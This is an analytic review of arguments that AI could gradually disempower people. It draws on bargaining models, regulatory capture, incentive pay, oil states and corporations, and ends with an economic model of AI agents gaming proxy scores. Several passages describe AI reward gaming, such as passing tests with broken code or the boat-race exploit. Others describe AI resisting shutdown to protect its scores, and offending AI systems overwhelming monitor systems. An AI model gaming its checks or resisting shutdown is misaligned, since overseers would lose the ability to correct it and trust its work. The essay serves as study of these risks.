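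Culture has also depended on people. Until recently, every story, slogan and belief needed people to invent it, repeat it and pass it on, which put some limit on ideas that ruin those who hold them. AI systems can now write a story, recommend it and discuss it with the reader. While people are still the audience, ideas have to hold their attention, though this doesn't ensure that the ideas are good for them. Once AI systems mostly read what other AI systems write, ideas will no longer need to hold people's attention.

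The cultural part of the argument is the hardest to assess. Ideas that harm their believers were spreading widely long before computers, and nobody has a good measure of how well a culture serves the people in it. Culture matters to the rest of the argument mainly because people's ideas determine whether they object to what is happening to their jobs and governments.

### What happens when a state lives on AI profits

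The most natural remedy for lost wages is to tax the companies that run the AI and give the money to everyone else. Suppose a country has funded nearly all of its government through taxes on wages and purchases. AI takes over most paid work, and that revenue shrinks. Parliament responds by taxing AI profits to fund public services and a monthly payment to every citizen. Nobody goes hungry, and the policy is popular.

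The treasury now depends on a handful of firms. When a minister proposes a rule that would cut their profits by a tenth, officials cite the government's own forecasts that it would also cut the budget by nearly a tenth. The firms can add that they might build their next data centres abroad. They don't have to bribe anyone, because the government already has a financial reason to reject the rule.

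Citizens have no matching threat. If they strike, tax revenue barely moves, and if they emigrate, the treasury saves a monthly payment. Money spent on their education used to come back as taxes on higher wages, but now it is only a cost. States that live on oil revenue are the usual comparison. Citizens can still vote, which in a country with honest elections gives the government a powerful reason to look after them. But voters who live on the monthly payment may oppose a rule that puts it at risk. The firms gain influence over the rules, weaker rules let the firms grow, and the state comes to depend on them even more.

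So a remedy that works in the economy weakens people's position in politics. Other remedies have similar problems. Voters could demand a public broadcaster to counter AI-generated persuasion, but a government that no longer needed those voters would control its budget. A country could restrict automation to protect wages, but its exporters would then lose business to countries that didn't, and its generals would worry about falling behind. Giving the state enough power to stand up to the AI companies also gives it more power over everyone else.

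### How much dependence protects people

Kulveit and colleagues describe a tendency but don't say how much institutions must depend on people to keep serving them. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, gives a formal answer using bargaining theory, which studies how two parties divide the gains from cooperation. In the model, people and AI divide one unit of resources, and the result depends on three numbers.

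- *h* is the share of resources people need to be as well off as they were before AI.
- *d* is the AI's dependence, the fraction of its output it would lose without people's cooperation.
- *c* is the cost people could impose on the AI if the two sides fell out, as a fraction of the most it could produce.

If the AI doesn't care about people, it will agree to leave them better off than before only if

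*h* < *d* + *c*

An indifferent party hands over resources only to keep the benefits of cooperation or to avoid a fight, so it will never give more than those two things are worth to it. Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive in people's hands. Under Mohseni's formula for people's welfare, they then need only a quarter of the resources to match their old standard of living. If the AI would lose 40% of its output without them, it could leave them that quarter and still be better off (assuming it doesn't have to give them more than this to keep them working). If it would lose only 20%, it would be worse off leaving them that quarter, unless people could also inflict a further loss of more than 5%.

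Meeting the condition makes a good deal possible but doesn't guarantee it. A party with enough bargaining power will offer only enough to keep the other side cooperating, which may be less than people had before AI. Growth helps because it makes people cheaper to satisfy. But once *d* and *c* have both fallen to zero, anything left to people is a loss to a party that doesn't care about them, however rich it is. People then keep their old standard of living only if the other party values their welfare for its own sake.

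The model treats AI as a party with goals of its own, but the argument about institutions doesn't need that assumption. Mohseni notes that if AI remains a tool, the other party is whoever controls it, and the outcome depends on how much those people care about everyone else. Laws protect the weak only while someone can punish those who break them. If people can no longer do that, enforcement must come from another AI system or a restraint inside the AI itself, and the laws will protect people only if that works.

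Much of this argument rests on Mohseni's assumptions that AI will depend less on people as it becomes more capable, and that the costs people can impose will shrink relative to what AI produces. But new kinds of work that only people can do might keep appearing, in which case AI might never stop depending on people.

### Why obedient AI would not be enough

Suppose every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. A hospital chain asks for lower costs, a minister for faster decisions on benefits, and a film studio for scripts that sell. Each gets what it asked for, and each now employs fewer people who could object to a bad decision. The public loses influence although nobody asked for that, and no single owner can give an instruction to preserve it on everyone's behalf. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think the problem would remain even if developers learned to make AI reliably obedient.

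An owner who saw the danger could hold back, but would be at a competitive disadvantage. A hospital that kept people in charge of its decisions might be slower and more expensive than one that did not. *Who's in Charge?* describes an early stage of this competition, in which people working alone lose out to teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams win on speed while their output drifts away from what their human members value, important work could go wrong before any AI system acts by itself.

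Someone can therefore understand the whole argument and still go along with the process it describes. *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) gives the example of American police departments that use cheap prediction software biased against people of colour. A chief who stops using it and pays staff to think about fairness instead may see reported crime rise and their own career suffer.

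In a comment on the essay, the researcher Rohin Shah doubts that short-term incentives are leading people astray here. He suggests that lower crime and lower costs with a biased algorithm might be better, all things considered, than higher crime with biased officers, and Clarke concedes the point. Many of the individual steps may therefore be good decisions, which makes it harder to hope that people will resist in time. Clarke adds that a sensible choice today can still entrench a tool that does more harm when later versions are more powerful.

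### What could make the loss hard to reverse

People have made bad bargains before and got out of them. Clarke suggests five reasons why they couldn't do so in Christiano's story of AI systems that pursue measurable goals. Most of these reasons apply just as well to institutions that no longer need people.

Three of the reasons explain delay. Two are already in Christiano's story: anyone who holds back alone falls behind, and people may disagree for a long time about whether anything is wrong. Clarke adds that this disagreement is hard to settle because the AI systems are improving the statistics everyone can see, while the complaint is a vague feeling that life could be better. The third reason is that people who profit from the systems lobby against restrictions, as oil companies have lobbied against climate laws.

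The other two reasons could make the loss permanent. The first is dependency. Clarke asks what would happen if researchers found that electricity was slowly making the future worse. People would try to modify the grid and would attack the research, but they would be very unlikely to switch the power off. AI could be even harder to give up, because people lose the skills it replaces. If AI systems replace most doctors, a country will save money by closing medical schools, and a later government that wants human doctors back will have nobody to train them. The second is that the AI systems themselves may resist, since switching them off would lower the scores they pursue. This mostly doesn't apply to obedient AI, though owners who profit from the systems could resist for their own reasons.

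*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines loss of control as the point at which people can no longer challenge decisions and change the arrangements in practice. AI taking over a job does not by itself meet this definition, and people can keep control without supervising every action or understanding every component. But a parliament with full legal authority to shut down the AI that runs its hospitals has lost control if patients would die within a week of the shutdown.

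Clarke supports the case with history. Farming may have made the average life worse for thousands of years, through epidemics, harder work and a poorer diet, although specialists disagree about some of the evidence. Farmers outnumbered foragers and displaced them, and after a few generations a farming community had too many people to feed and too few hunting skills to go back. In New Zealand, Māori tribes bought guns from the British because tribes without guns suffered terribly in intertribal wars. Each tribe gained from trading, and around 540 chiefs signed a treaty that they knew would bring more settlers. The British bought over 30% of the country in 1848, for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. When Māori interests later conflicted with their own, the British broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war.

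These cases show that a people can lose control of its future through a series of trades that each made sense, but we can't infer from them how often this happens, because Clarke chose cases that went badly. Clarke calls the evidence far from decisive and suggests looking for cases in which people turned back. The worldwide phase-out of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer is presumably one.

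In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that Kulveit and colleagues underrate resistance because they describe only feedback that makes things worse. In their scenario, society slides towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas real societies argue about new technology, organise against it and sometimes fight over it. Jedlička adds that the expectation of very powerful AI could provoke a major conflict before such AI exists.

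Mohseni's model predicts opposition. People who expect a worse deal later have a reason to halt AI development while they still can, and the other side would benefit from making binding promises before that happens. Timing matters because a general strike would do far less damage in a fully automated country than in one that runs on human labour. Jedlička gives good reason to doubt that people will lose power without resisting, but resistance may not achieve much if it comes after they have lost their leverage.

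Mohseni also finds a point of no return in a population of AI systems that police one another. Suppose well-behaved systems leave people a quarter of the resources they handle, while offenders keep everything and so grow faster. If all the monitors were honest, they would catch and shut down half the offenders. Offenders then die out if they make up less than half the population, but above half, too few honest monitors remain and the offenders take over. People could avoid this by keeping the monitors separate from the systems they watch.

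### Did institutions serve people before AI?

All of this assumes that institutions now serve people to some extent. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts most of the mechanism but disputes claim 1. It asks how anyone established that social systems are "fairly aligned", and gives evidence from the United States that they are not. Schools adopted digital technology under pressure from funding rules, before anyone knew whether it helped children learn. The share of adults in the lowest band of literacy rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. In 1987 regulators dropped a rule that required broadcasters to treat public issues fairly, and partisan programmes then became very profitable. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and concluded that a majority generally loses when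 it disagrees with economic elites or organised interests.

If this is right, people may have less to lose than Kulveit and colleagues suppose, which would make AI's arrival less of a turning point. Or the decline may have already started, leaving voters and institutions too weak to correct what comes next. The essayist draws the second conclusion, so the objection makes the forecast more pessimistic. It also makes the forecast harder to test, because anyone who blames AI for a failing institution would have to show that the institution wasn't failing anyway.

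Part of Kulveit and colleagues' reply is already in a footnote to claim 1, where they say only that AI threatens whatever alignment exists, not that present systems are just or fully satisfy people. The essayist notices that they write "fairly aligned" in the text but claim only some degree of alignment in the footnote. This criticism is fair, and it leaves the size of the possible loss uncertain. Still, claim 3 needs only the weaker version, since even a health service with long waiting lists is much better than none.

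The finding by Gilens and Page may even strengthen this case. It concerns influence over policy and is weak evidence about how well people live. If ordinary Americans rarely get their way against the rich and yet have schools, pensions and safe drinking water, something other than their votes must be protecting them. Plausibly, it is the need for healthy, educated and fairly contented workers. If that is right, people rely on implicit alignment more than they realise, and losing it would hurt them more.

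Slavery is a harder problem for claim 2. Plantation owners depended almost completely on the work of enslaved people and brutalised them, so dependence alone doesn't make institutions serve people. Mohseni's model suggests that people gain from being needed when they can withhold something the institution can't easily get elsewhere, which is why the freedom to leave a job and the right to form a union made such a difference. If several groups can supply the same thing, they undercut one another, and each ends up with no more than it would have had without a deal. Having no deal may be terrible if the institution can take what it needs by force.

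Kulveit and colleagues could accept this amendment and keep most of their argument, since AI threatens the power to withhold work more directly than almost any earlier technology. But the same history also counts against them, because many of the people who successfully campaigned to abolish slavery had nothing to gain from it. If moral conviction explains much of the protection people have today, a good part of that protection could remain after institutions stop needing them.

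## How well the comparisons with captured regulators, companies and oil states hold

Nobody has seen an economy that runs without human workers, so people on all sides of this argument reason from existing institutions. Besides slavery, they cite regulators that favoured the industries they oversaw, employees who neglected whatever their bonus didn't cover, companies that put profit first, and governments that depended on oil revenue. Such a comparison is evidence about AI only if the cause of the trouble in the older case would also be present with AI; otherwise it only illustrates the worry.

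### Captured regulators

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit. One example was the US quotas on imported oil, which he estimated cost consumers at least $5 billion a year. That was about $25 per American, too little to make most people study oil policy, let alone organise a campaign against the quotas. The gains went to a much smaller group of refiners and oil producers, who had a strong reason to lobby.

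Elections don't easily fix this. A politician who refuses favours to ten industries will face ten well-funded campaigns to replace them, and cannot win office on the support of voters who are each slightly annoyed about one of the ten. Stigler also explained why an industry might ask for rules that limit competition instead of cash. The oil industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion from the Treasury, but new refiners would have entered the market to claim a share.

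Stigler's best evidence came from state limits on the weight of trucks. By the early 1930s every American state had such limits, and the railways had begun to lose short-distance freight to trucks. The limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where the average rail journey was longer (so that trucks threatened the railways less), and where roads were better. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

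That rule is hard to explain without the railways, but the general pattern has an innocent explanation. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that thinly populated states would have longer rail journeys, and that heavy trucks endanger fewer people there. Stigler tested whether larger and more urban occupations got licensing laws earlier, and admitted that the results were "not robust". Within about a decade of Stigler's article, the United States deregulated airlines, trucking and natural gas, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that industries hold on to rules that keep rivals out.

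Later writers often claimed capture on even thinner evidence. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, give the example of a letter from 1892, in which a corporate lawyer advised a railway president not to fight the new railway commission, because it would come round to the railways' view of things. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but it only proves that one lawyer expected it. Nor is it enough to show that an industry did well out of a rule, since almost any rule makes somebody better off. Carpenter and Moss ask for three things:

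- an account of the public interest that is definite enough for someone to show it is wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- evidence that the industry intended the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

The evidence does not support some famous cases of regulatory capture. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasting, and historians supposed that established stations had arranged this to shut out competitors. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, report that a closer study found essentially no evidence of this. Every major interest group, including listeners, had supported the decision.

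AI companies could capture their regulators in the way Stigler described. A few firms have a great deal at stake in the rules, while the harm from a bad rule would be spread thinly across everyone else. But a rule that helps the biggest firms may also be a good rule. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports the economist Sam Peltzman's observation that large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a medicine safe and effective far more easily than small ones. Requiring a licence for powerful AI models might likewise protect the public and entrench the largest developers.

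The argument about narrow objectives doesn't describe capture as Carpenter and Moss define it, because their definition requires intent. Suppose a welfare office adopts AI software whose objective is to close as many cases as possible each day. Over the years the office rewrites its forms and rules to suit the software, and claimants with complicated lives get worse decisions. In an interview with ProMarket, Carpenter suggests judging the public interest by the purposes written into statutes, and by that standard the office has departed from the public interest. But nobody lobbied for the change, and perhaps nobody gained from it, so Carpenter and Moss would more likely call it bureaucratic drift.

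This affects the choice of remedy. A ban on officials taking jobs in the industry can weaken a lobby, but it would not change the software. Courts and journalists could help in either case because they can examine the decisions themselves, whereas an investigator who looked only for a culprit would find nothing wrong at the welfare office.

One part of Stigler's mechanism does carry over. If the software wastes an hour a year for each of a million claimants, hardly any of them will think the policy worth fighting, and the harm can last even though nobody defends it. Some cases also fall between lobbying and drift. Moss and Carpenter describe "cultural capture", in which regulators sincerely come to see the world as the industry does. Officials who got most of their analysis from AI systems built by the firms they regulate might be especially prone to it.

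Moss and Carpenter think that most regulation suffers at worst from weak capture, in which special interests reduce its benefits but the public is still better off with it than without it. They suspect that capture bad enough to justify scrapping a regulator is rare, and they compare capture to a chronic disease that people have to keep managing. Even the Civil Aeronautics Board, which by 1971 had not let in a single new major airline since its creation in 1938, eventually lost control of the market, though that took about forty years. The history of capture supports the claim that correction is slow, but gives little support to the claim that institutions gradually become impossible to correct, unless AI also weakens the courts, newspapers and public procedures that have kept capture in check.

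### Pay that rewards part of a job

Incentive pay is a closer match for the welfare office, because the employer and the employee may both mean well. The management scholar Steven Kerr collected examples in *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975). One was orphanages, which were supposed to place children in good homes. A director's budget, staff and prestige grew with the number of children in residence, so placing children quickly would have reduced all three.

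Such a mismatch isn't always a mistake. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, reply that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, so a reward that looks foolish given one goal may serve the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, offer a theory of when a reward does more harm than good.

In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer pays according to whatever it can measure. The two sides' combined gain is

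*B* − *C* − ½*rV*

Here *B* is the value of the work to the employer and *C* is the burden of the effort on the worker. *V* is the variance, or unpredictability, of the worker's pay, and *r* is how much the worker dislikes risk. A bonus makes the worker try harder, but it also raises *V*, since luck affects every measured result. In older models with a single task, this risk was the main reason to keep bonuses small. Given those models, economists were puzzled that so many people earn a flat wage.

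Adding a second task helps solve the puzzle. Suppose a teacher will happily work eight hours a day for a flat salary and doesn't mind how the hours are divided. The school asks for four hours on basic skills and four on curiosity and clear writing. Suppose also that the value of each is the square root of the hours spent on it, so each extra hour adds less than the one before. The day is then worth 2 + 2 = 4. Now the school adds a bonus for test scores, which cover only basic skills. The teacher responds by working ten hours, all on basic skills. The day is now worth √10, or about 3.2, so the pupils are worse off even though the teacher is working harder.

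Halving the bonus wouldn't help. If an hour of either task takes the teacher the same effort, even a small bonus is enough to make them favour the tested skills. The best contract can therefore be a fixed wage, even if the test measures basic skills very accurately. More generally, Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer should reward a measurable task less strongly the harder it is to measure the other tasks that compete for the worker's time.

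Real employment contracts fit the theory fairly well. Electronics firms tend to use their own sales staff, rather than independent agents, when parts of the job are hard to measure. People who run franchised shops have strong incentives, while managers of identical company-owned shops get no incentive pay. In the theory, this is because franchisees own the business, so they also have a reason to look after what the monthly sales figures leave out. These patterns could have other causes.

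When the model is applied to AI, the developer is the employer, the AI system is the worker, and the training reward is the bonus. Like the theorem on omitted features, the model predicts that a measured goal will draw effort away from everything else. Unlike the theorem, it also provides guidance on how strongly to reward that goal.

Unlike the teacher, an AI system may not dislike risk. Employers have to compensate people for unpredictable pay, which gives them a reason to keep bonuses modest even when the measure is good. Developers don't have to compensate their software for risk, so they may be tempted to push harder on a flawed measure than an employer would.

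A fixed salary works only because people are willing to do eight decent hours of work for it, whether from habit, pride or enjoyment. A robot that learns everything from its reward has no comparable willingness, since it does nothing useful without the reward. Language models are somewhere in between, because they learn a good deal from text about how people do a job properly before anyone rewards them. Light training on top of that may be the closest a developer can get to paying a salary.

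Some of the other remedies are easier to apply to AI. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest splitting jobs, so that one worker does the measurable tasks under strong incentives and another does the rest under weaker ones. They also suggest restricting what else a worker may do, so that the employer doesn't have to offer rewards large enough to compete with those activities. A developer can likewise give the unmeasured work to a different system or a person, and can limit which files and accounts a system can access, but both remedies assume that somebody has thought of the unmeasured work.

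Economists call a contract *incomplete* if it doesn't say what should happen in every situation, and almost every contract is incomplete. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield applied this idea to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), which Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) counts among the most important work on AI and the principal-agent problem. Suppose a firm pays someone to carry boxes across a room, and a vase is in the way. The worker walks around it, although the contract never mentioned vases, because the worker knows from custom what the employer would want. If the worker smashes the vase anyway, a court can decide who pays. A robot rewarded for each delivered box has only that reward to guide it.

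Kolt considers a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. A human employee would understand without being told that fraud is unacceptable, or at least that it could lead to prison. Kolt warns that incentives, monitoring and legal enforcement might not work on software that acts at superhuman speed and makes decisions nobody can interpret.

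The gap has narrowed in one respect since 2019. Language models are trained on text about vases and fraud, and they can often infer what an employer would have wanted. Whether they act on that knowledge depends on what their training rewarded.

### Companies as artificial agents

Companies have the same difficulty acting on what they know. In Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander writes that the people at Facebook know well that users value friendships offline, but the company has no incentive to act on this. Such similarities have led some people to say that companies already are the artificial minds others fear, as in Quiet Babylon's *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*.

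Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, argues that a large company is an artificial agent. A leading AI textbook defines an agent as anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, and a large company does both. It also makes plans and keeps its knowledge in files and in its employees' heads. It is distinct from any of its members, which is how Apple could fire its founder Steve Jobs in 1985. Kuipers thinks the risk of robots taking over is very small and that people should worry more about the artificial agents they already live with.

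The comparison with companies doesn't settle much, because people draw opposite conclusions from it. Some conclude that AI will be as ruthless as the worst companies. Others conclude that AI will be manageable, since companies have helped to make people far richer and haven't killed everyone. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang concluded that Silicon Valley billionaires fear ruthless AI because they unconsciously recognise their own way of doing business in it.

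Alexander agrees that companies and advanced AI are both optimisers that may understand human values without pursuing them. But he thinks it absurd to use the resemblance as evidence that AI is safe. Stars resemble fusion power plants, and nobody takes this as proof that engineers will never build a fusion power plant. (Several readers objected in the comments that Chiang was really writing about capitalism and hardly argued about AI at all, which seems a fair reading of the passages Alexander quotes.)

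Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, argues that companies are restrained partly by their own staff. Tobacco companies have behaved appallingly, but they consist of people, who would balk at a plan that destroyed everyone, including themselves. Employees' private interests also limit what they will do for the company. An executive who had a rival assassinated would risk prison, while most of the profit would go to the shareholders.

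The law restrains companies more loosely. Kuipers explains that American directors may consider workers, neighbours and the environment if they can justify doing so as good for shareholders in the long run. In 2010 a court ruled against Craigslist's founders for protecting their company's culture at the expense of a shareholder, eBay. So the law permits a company to behave decently but often doesn't require it. It may have a stronger effect when it penalises managers personally.

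Companies are also slow. *Are corporations superintelligent* notes that no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute. Adding people also doesn't make a company much wiser than its best employee. Arbital gives the example of a firm the size of Microsoft taking up the board game Go in 2010. The firm could have picked its strongest player, but it would not have played far above that player's level and would have lost to a world champion. People in governments, the press and rival firms think at the same speed as the company's employees and can often see what the company is doing.

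Employees who might refuse an order, fear of prison, and the limits of human speed all restrain human institutions. AI systems don't come with any of these restraints. Developers can partly make up for this by training a system to refuse certain orders, and courts can still punish its owner. But somebody has to build these protections on purpose, whereas a company gets employees who might refuse orders simply by hiring people.

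Kuipers notes one difference in AI's favour. Companies that fail to protect their wealth go under, so those that remain behave as if they wanted to survive. A robot may lack this drive, because people design it. (The difference would shrink if developers kept whichever systems earned the most and dropped the rest, since that is selection too.)

AI is also easier to experiment on. Before releasing an AI system, developers can put a thousand copies through different invented crises and see which ones lie, which nobody can do with an oil company. They can then retrain the system and repeat the tests. A company's priorities are much harder to change. Kuipers observes that internal checks usually stop even a founder or chief executive from changing them very much. Being able to test and retrain AI is an advantage, but it is limited to what the tests cover, as the example of the two trains showed.

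Companies are the main users of AI, although these comparisons treat the two as separate. Kuipers imagines that this use could lead to a financial firm with no human workers, or even shareholders. Such a firm could keep its property, its right to sue and its drive for profit, but it would have lost the people whose moral sense Kuipers hopes companies will learn to use. Because only the staff of the same institution would have changed, this is no longer an analogy. How much worse the firm would behave depends on how far employees' scruples restrain companies today, and neither Kuipers nor Arbital has figures for that.

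### States that live on oil

Some governments already depend little on their people for taxes. Political scientists call a state that lives on income from oil or minerals a *rentier state*, and the damage this may do is part of what they call the *resource curse*. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross explained how such income could harm democracy. A government that collects little tax faces fewer demands for a say in how it spends its money. It can also buy support with subsidies and public jobs, and pay soldiers and police to suppress those who still oppose it. Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, after allowing for income and several other differences.

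Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply this to AI in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays. In their analogy, AI takes the place of oil, and whoever controls AI takes the place of the regime that controls the wells. They make the same argument as the one about losing implicit alignment, but add a historical precedent.

The oil-state precedent is disputed. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo object that researchers who compare countries with each other can mistake older differences for effects of oil. The Gulf monarchies, for example, were not democracies before drilling began. Haber and Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods, some from as early as 1800, to see whether greater reliance on oil and minerals made a country less democratic than it would otherwise have been. In general it didn't, and some of their results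 suggested that it made countries more democratic.

Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen answered in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the harm appears only from about the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies and began keeping far more of the revenue. If that is right, the danger comes from rulers controlling the revenue, not from the oil itself. It would then matter a great deal whether AI profits go to governments, a few companies or a wide range of owners.

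Norway is the usual counterexample. It had been a parliamentary democracy for generations when drillers found a huge offshore oil field in 1969. The state taxes oil profits heavily and puts the money into an investment fund. Under its budget rule, the government should normally spend only the fund's expected real return, estimated at 3% a year since 2017. A rich democracy that expects large revenues from AI looks more like Norway in 1969 than like a Gulf monarchy, so there is good reason to doubt that the money alone would ruin it.

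Despite its oil, Norway still needs its citizens, who do most of the country's work, pay substantial taxes on their wages and purchases, serve in its army and staff its ministries. Even the harshest oil regime needs soldiers who will obey. Oil can replace taxpayers, but AI might also replace soldiers and officials. So full automation could endanger people even if Haber and Menaldo are right about oil. The misery of some oil states also doesn't show that full automation would be dangerous, because none of them has come close to it.

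Other parts of the resource curse may have no counterpart in AI. Oil prices swing, and an oil boom can push up a country's currency until its other exporters go out of business. Oil is also fixed in place, so whoever controls the territory gets the income. AI companies can move to another country, and other people can copy software. That might spread the gains more widely than oil did, or leave most governments with little to tax.

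### Which comparisons supply a mechanism

Incentive pay has the best-developed mechanism of these comparisons. Holmstrom and Milgrom's result depends on effort being limited and some tasks being easier to measure than others. Both conditions can affect machines as easily as teachers, so the result supports the premise that a narrow objective takes resources from whatever it omits. Capture theory explains why small, scattered losses go uncorrected. It applies unchanged to lobbying by AI companies, but it can't explain how software leads an office astray when nobody wanted that. The oil-state comparison also offers a mechanism for neglect, though the evidence for it is disputed even in the case of oil.

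Calling companies a kind of AI mostly illustrates the argument rather than supporting it. Companies will provide better evidence as they replace employees with AI, because researchers could then check whether firms break more rules once they have fewer people who can refuse an order.

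## The case that markets and revised objectives limit the damage

Organisations that reward the wrong thing often stop, because it costs them money or embarrasses them. A shop that pays its staff per sale, for example, will change the bonus when customers start returning things they never wanted. Some sceptics expect much the same with AI. They can accept that a fixed proxy, pursued without limit, would do great harm, but they doubt that anyone would leave it fixed for long.

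### Mistakes that people caught

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, raises three objections to Christiano's story of AI systems that pursue measurable goals, without claiming that any of them is decisive. One objection draws on the experience of the mathematician George Dantzig, who in the late 1940s invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient way to solve a large class of planning problems. Dantzig later used it to plan his own meals. He collected careful data and told his wife to serve whatever the computer recommended. It recommended 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next recommendation included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he gave up and ate a common-sense diet.

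The post describes this as typical of powerful new methods, which people try on all sorts of problems and drop where the answers are absurd. Meanwhile, the same algorithm did a lot of good elsewhere.

Another objection is the absence of evidence. If AI were pushing the world towards measurable goals at the expense of everything else, some of the damage should already be visible. When the post appeared, AI had little effect on the economy, so the lack of visible damage proved little. Christiano's defenders could also point to biased algorithms as an early sign, since nobody can really measure whether an algorithm is fair. Companies now use AI much more widely, which makes the objection easier to test. Clear evidence of harm would also weaken the historical objection by suggesting that Dantzig's diet was unrepresentative.

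The remaining objection is that measurability may not deserve special attention. AI progress is uneven in many ways, for instance between tasks with plenty of data and tasks with little, and it isn't obvious that the gap between easily measured tasks and other tasks will matter most. A possible reply is that better AI will probably close most of the other gaps. It could stay difficult for longer to get AI to do what people mean when they can reward only what they measure.

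The best-known cases of AI gaming its reward look reassuring. In OpenAI's *faulty reward functions*, an AI system playing a boat-racing game found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored 20% higher on average than human players. OpenAI called this "harmless and amusing" in a video game, but also a sign of a more general problem with proxies. Google DeepMind (2020) mentions a robot that learned to flip a block over instead of doing what its designers wanted.

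The researchers could easily see these mistakes and had good reason to fix them. But a list of known mistakes includes only those that somebody caught, so it is weak evidence about the rest. Google DeepMind warned that researchers' skill at specifying tasks must keep up with AI systems' skill at finding unexpected solutions. Mistakes are much harder to spot when auditing AI-written accounts for a hundred companies than when watching a boat go round in circles instead of racing.

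Dantzig was well placed to correct his computer's answer because he saw it before acting on it, could rewrite the problem, and would have had to drink the vinegar himself. The sceptics' case depends on how often someone can likewise notice harm from AI, has the power to act, and has a reason to do so. Markets are most likely to provide the reason.

### How prices can restrain an AI agent

A company loses money when its AI wastes effort. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, works out how far this restrains the AI. (Pinter works at the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, but the paper gives the author's views and not the bank's.)

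In the model, each firm owns a fixed amount of AI capacity, *A*. An AI agent divides it between useful work, *a*, and an unauthorised task, *b*, which only raises a proxy score. The agent might, for instance, write software that passes its tests but doesn't work. The owner knows the agent's objective but cannot control how the agent uses the capacity. After the agent has chosen, the owner hires workers, who are more productive when *a* is larger.

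The agent cares about the firm's profit and about its own score. If it diverts anything at all, it diverts capacity up to the point where

*m* × Π′(*a*) = ψ / (*b*₀ + *b*)

On the left side, Π′(*a*) is the extra profit from one more unit of useful work, and *m* is the share of that profit people expect to keep after allowing for the risk of a disaster. The right side is the extra score from diverting one more unit, where ψ measures how much the agent values the score and *b*₀ sets how quickly the reward for further diversion declines. When the two sides are equal, the last unit of capacity is worth the same to the agent in either use.

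Suppose AI agents everywhere go from diverting nothing to diverting half their capacity. Firms then have half as much useful AI, so they want fewer workers at the old wage. The model fixes the number of workers, so the wage falls until firms hire them all again. Cheaper labour then makes each unit of useful AI more profitable. With the figures from Pinter's main example, output and wages fall by 13%, and the extra profit from one more unit of useful AI rises by 74%. It would have risen by 59% even at the old wage, because useful AI had become scarcer.

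Diversion makes honest work more rewarding, which draws agents back to it. An agent that cares little enough about its score diverts nothing. This is a strong point for the sceptics, because it means an AI system can have a flawed objective and never act on it.

The restraint works only on an agent whose objective gives some weight to profit, perhaps because the firm's revenue pays for the agent's computing power. An agent that optimised only its score would divert everything, whatever happened to wages.

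### How a shared risk weakens the restraint

Diversion in this model also endangers other firms. The more capacity AI agents divert in total, the higher the chance of a disaster that destroys part of the whole economy's output. As an example of AI agents affecting systems outside their own firm, Pinter cites a hacking incident in July 2026 that involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If total diversion is *X*, the chance of disaster is

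*q* = 1 − *e*^(−ξ*X*)

where ξ measures how sensitive the risk is to diversion. If a fraction ρ of output survives a disaster, people expect to keep a share *m* = 1 − *q* + ρ*q*.

A disaster would destroy profits, but the agent would keep credit for the tests it had passed. A higher risk of disaster therefore makes useful work less attractive than chasing the score. Agents then shift more effort towards the score, which raises the risk again. This feedback would disappear if a disaster cut the score by the same proportion as the profits.

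Each agent's choice now depends on what it expects the others to do, so the same economy can settle at different levels of diversion. Pinter's main example has three equilibria, levels at which agents' expectations turn out to be correct. The table gives the risk and returns at each.

| Capacity diverted | Chance of disaster | Income people expect to keep | Profit from one more useful unit | The same, allowing for disaster |
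|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 86% | 0.205 | 0.177 |
| 35% | 83% | 18% | 0.284 | 0.051 |
| 87% | 99% | 2.3% | 1.05 | 0.024 |

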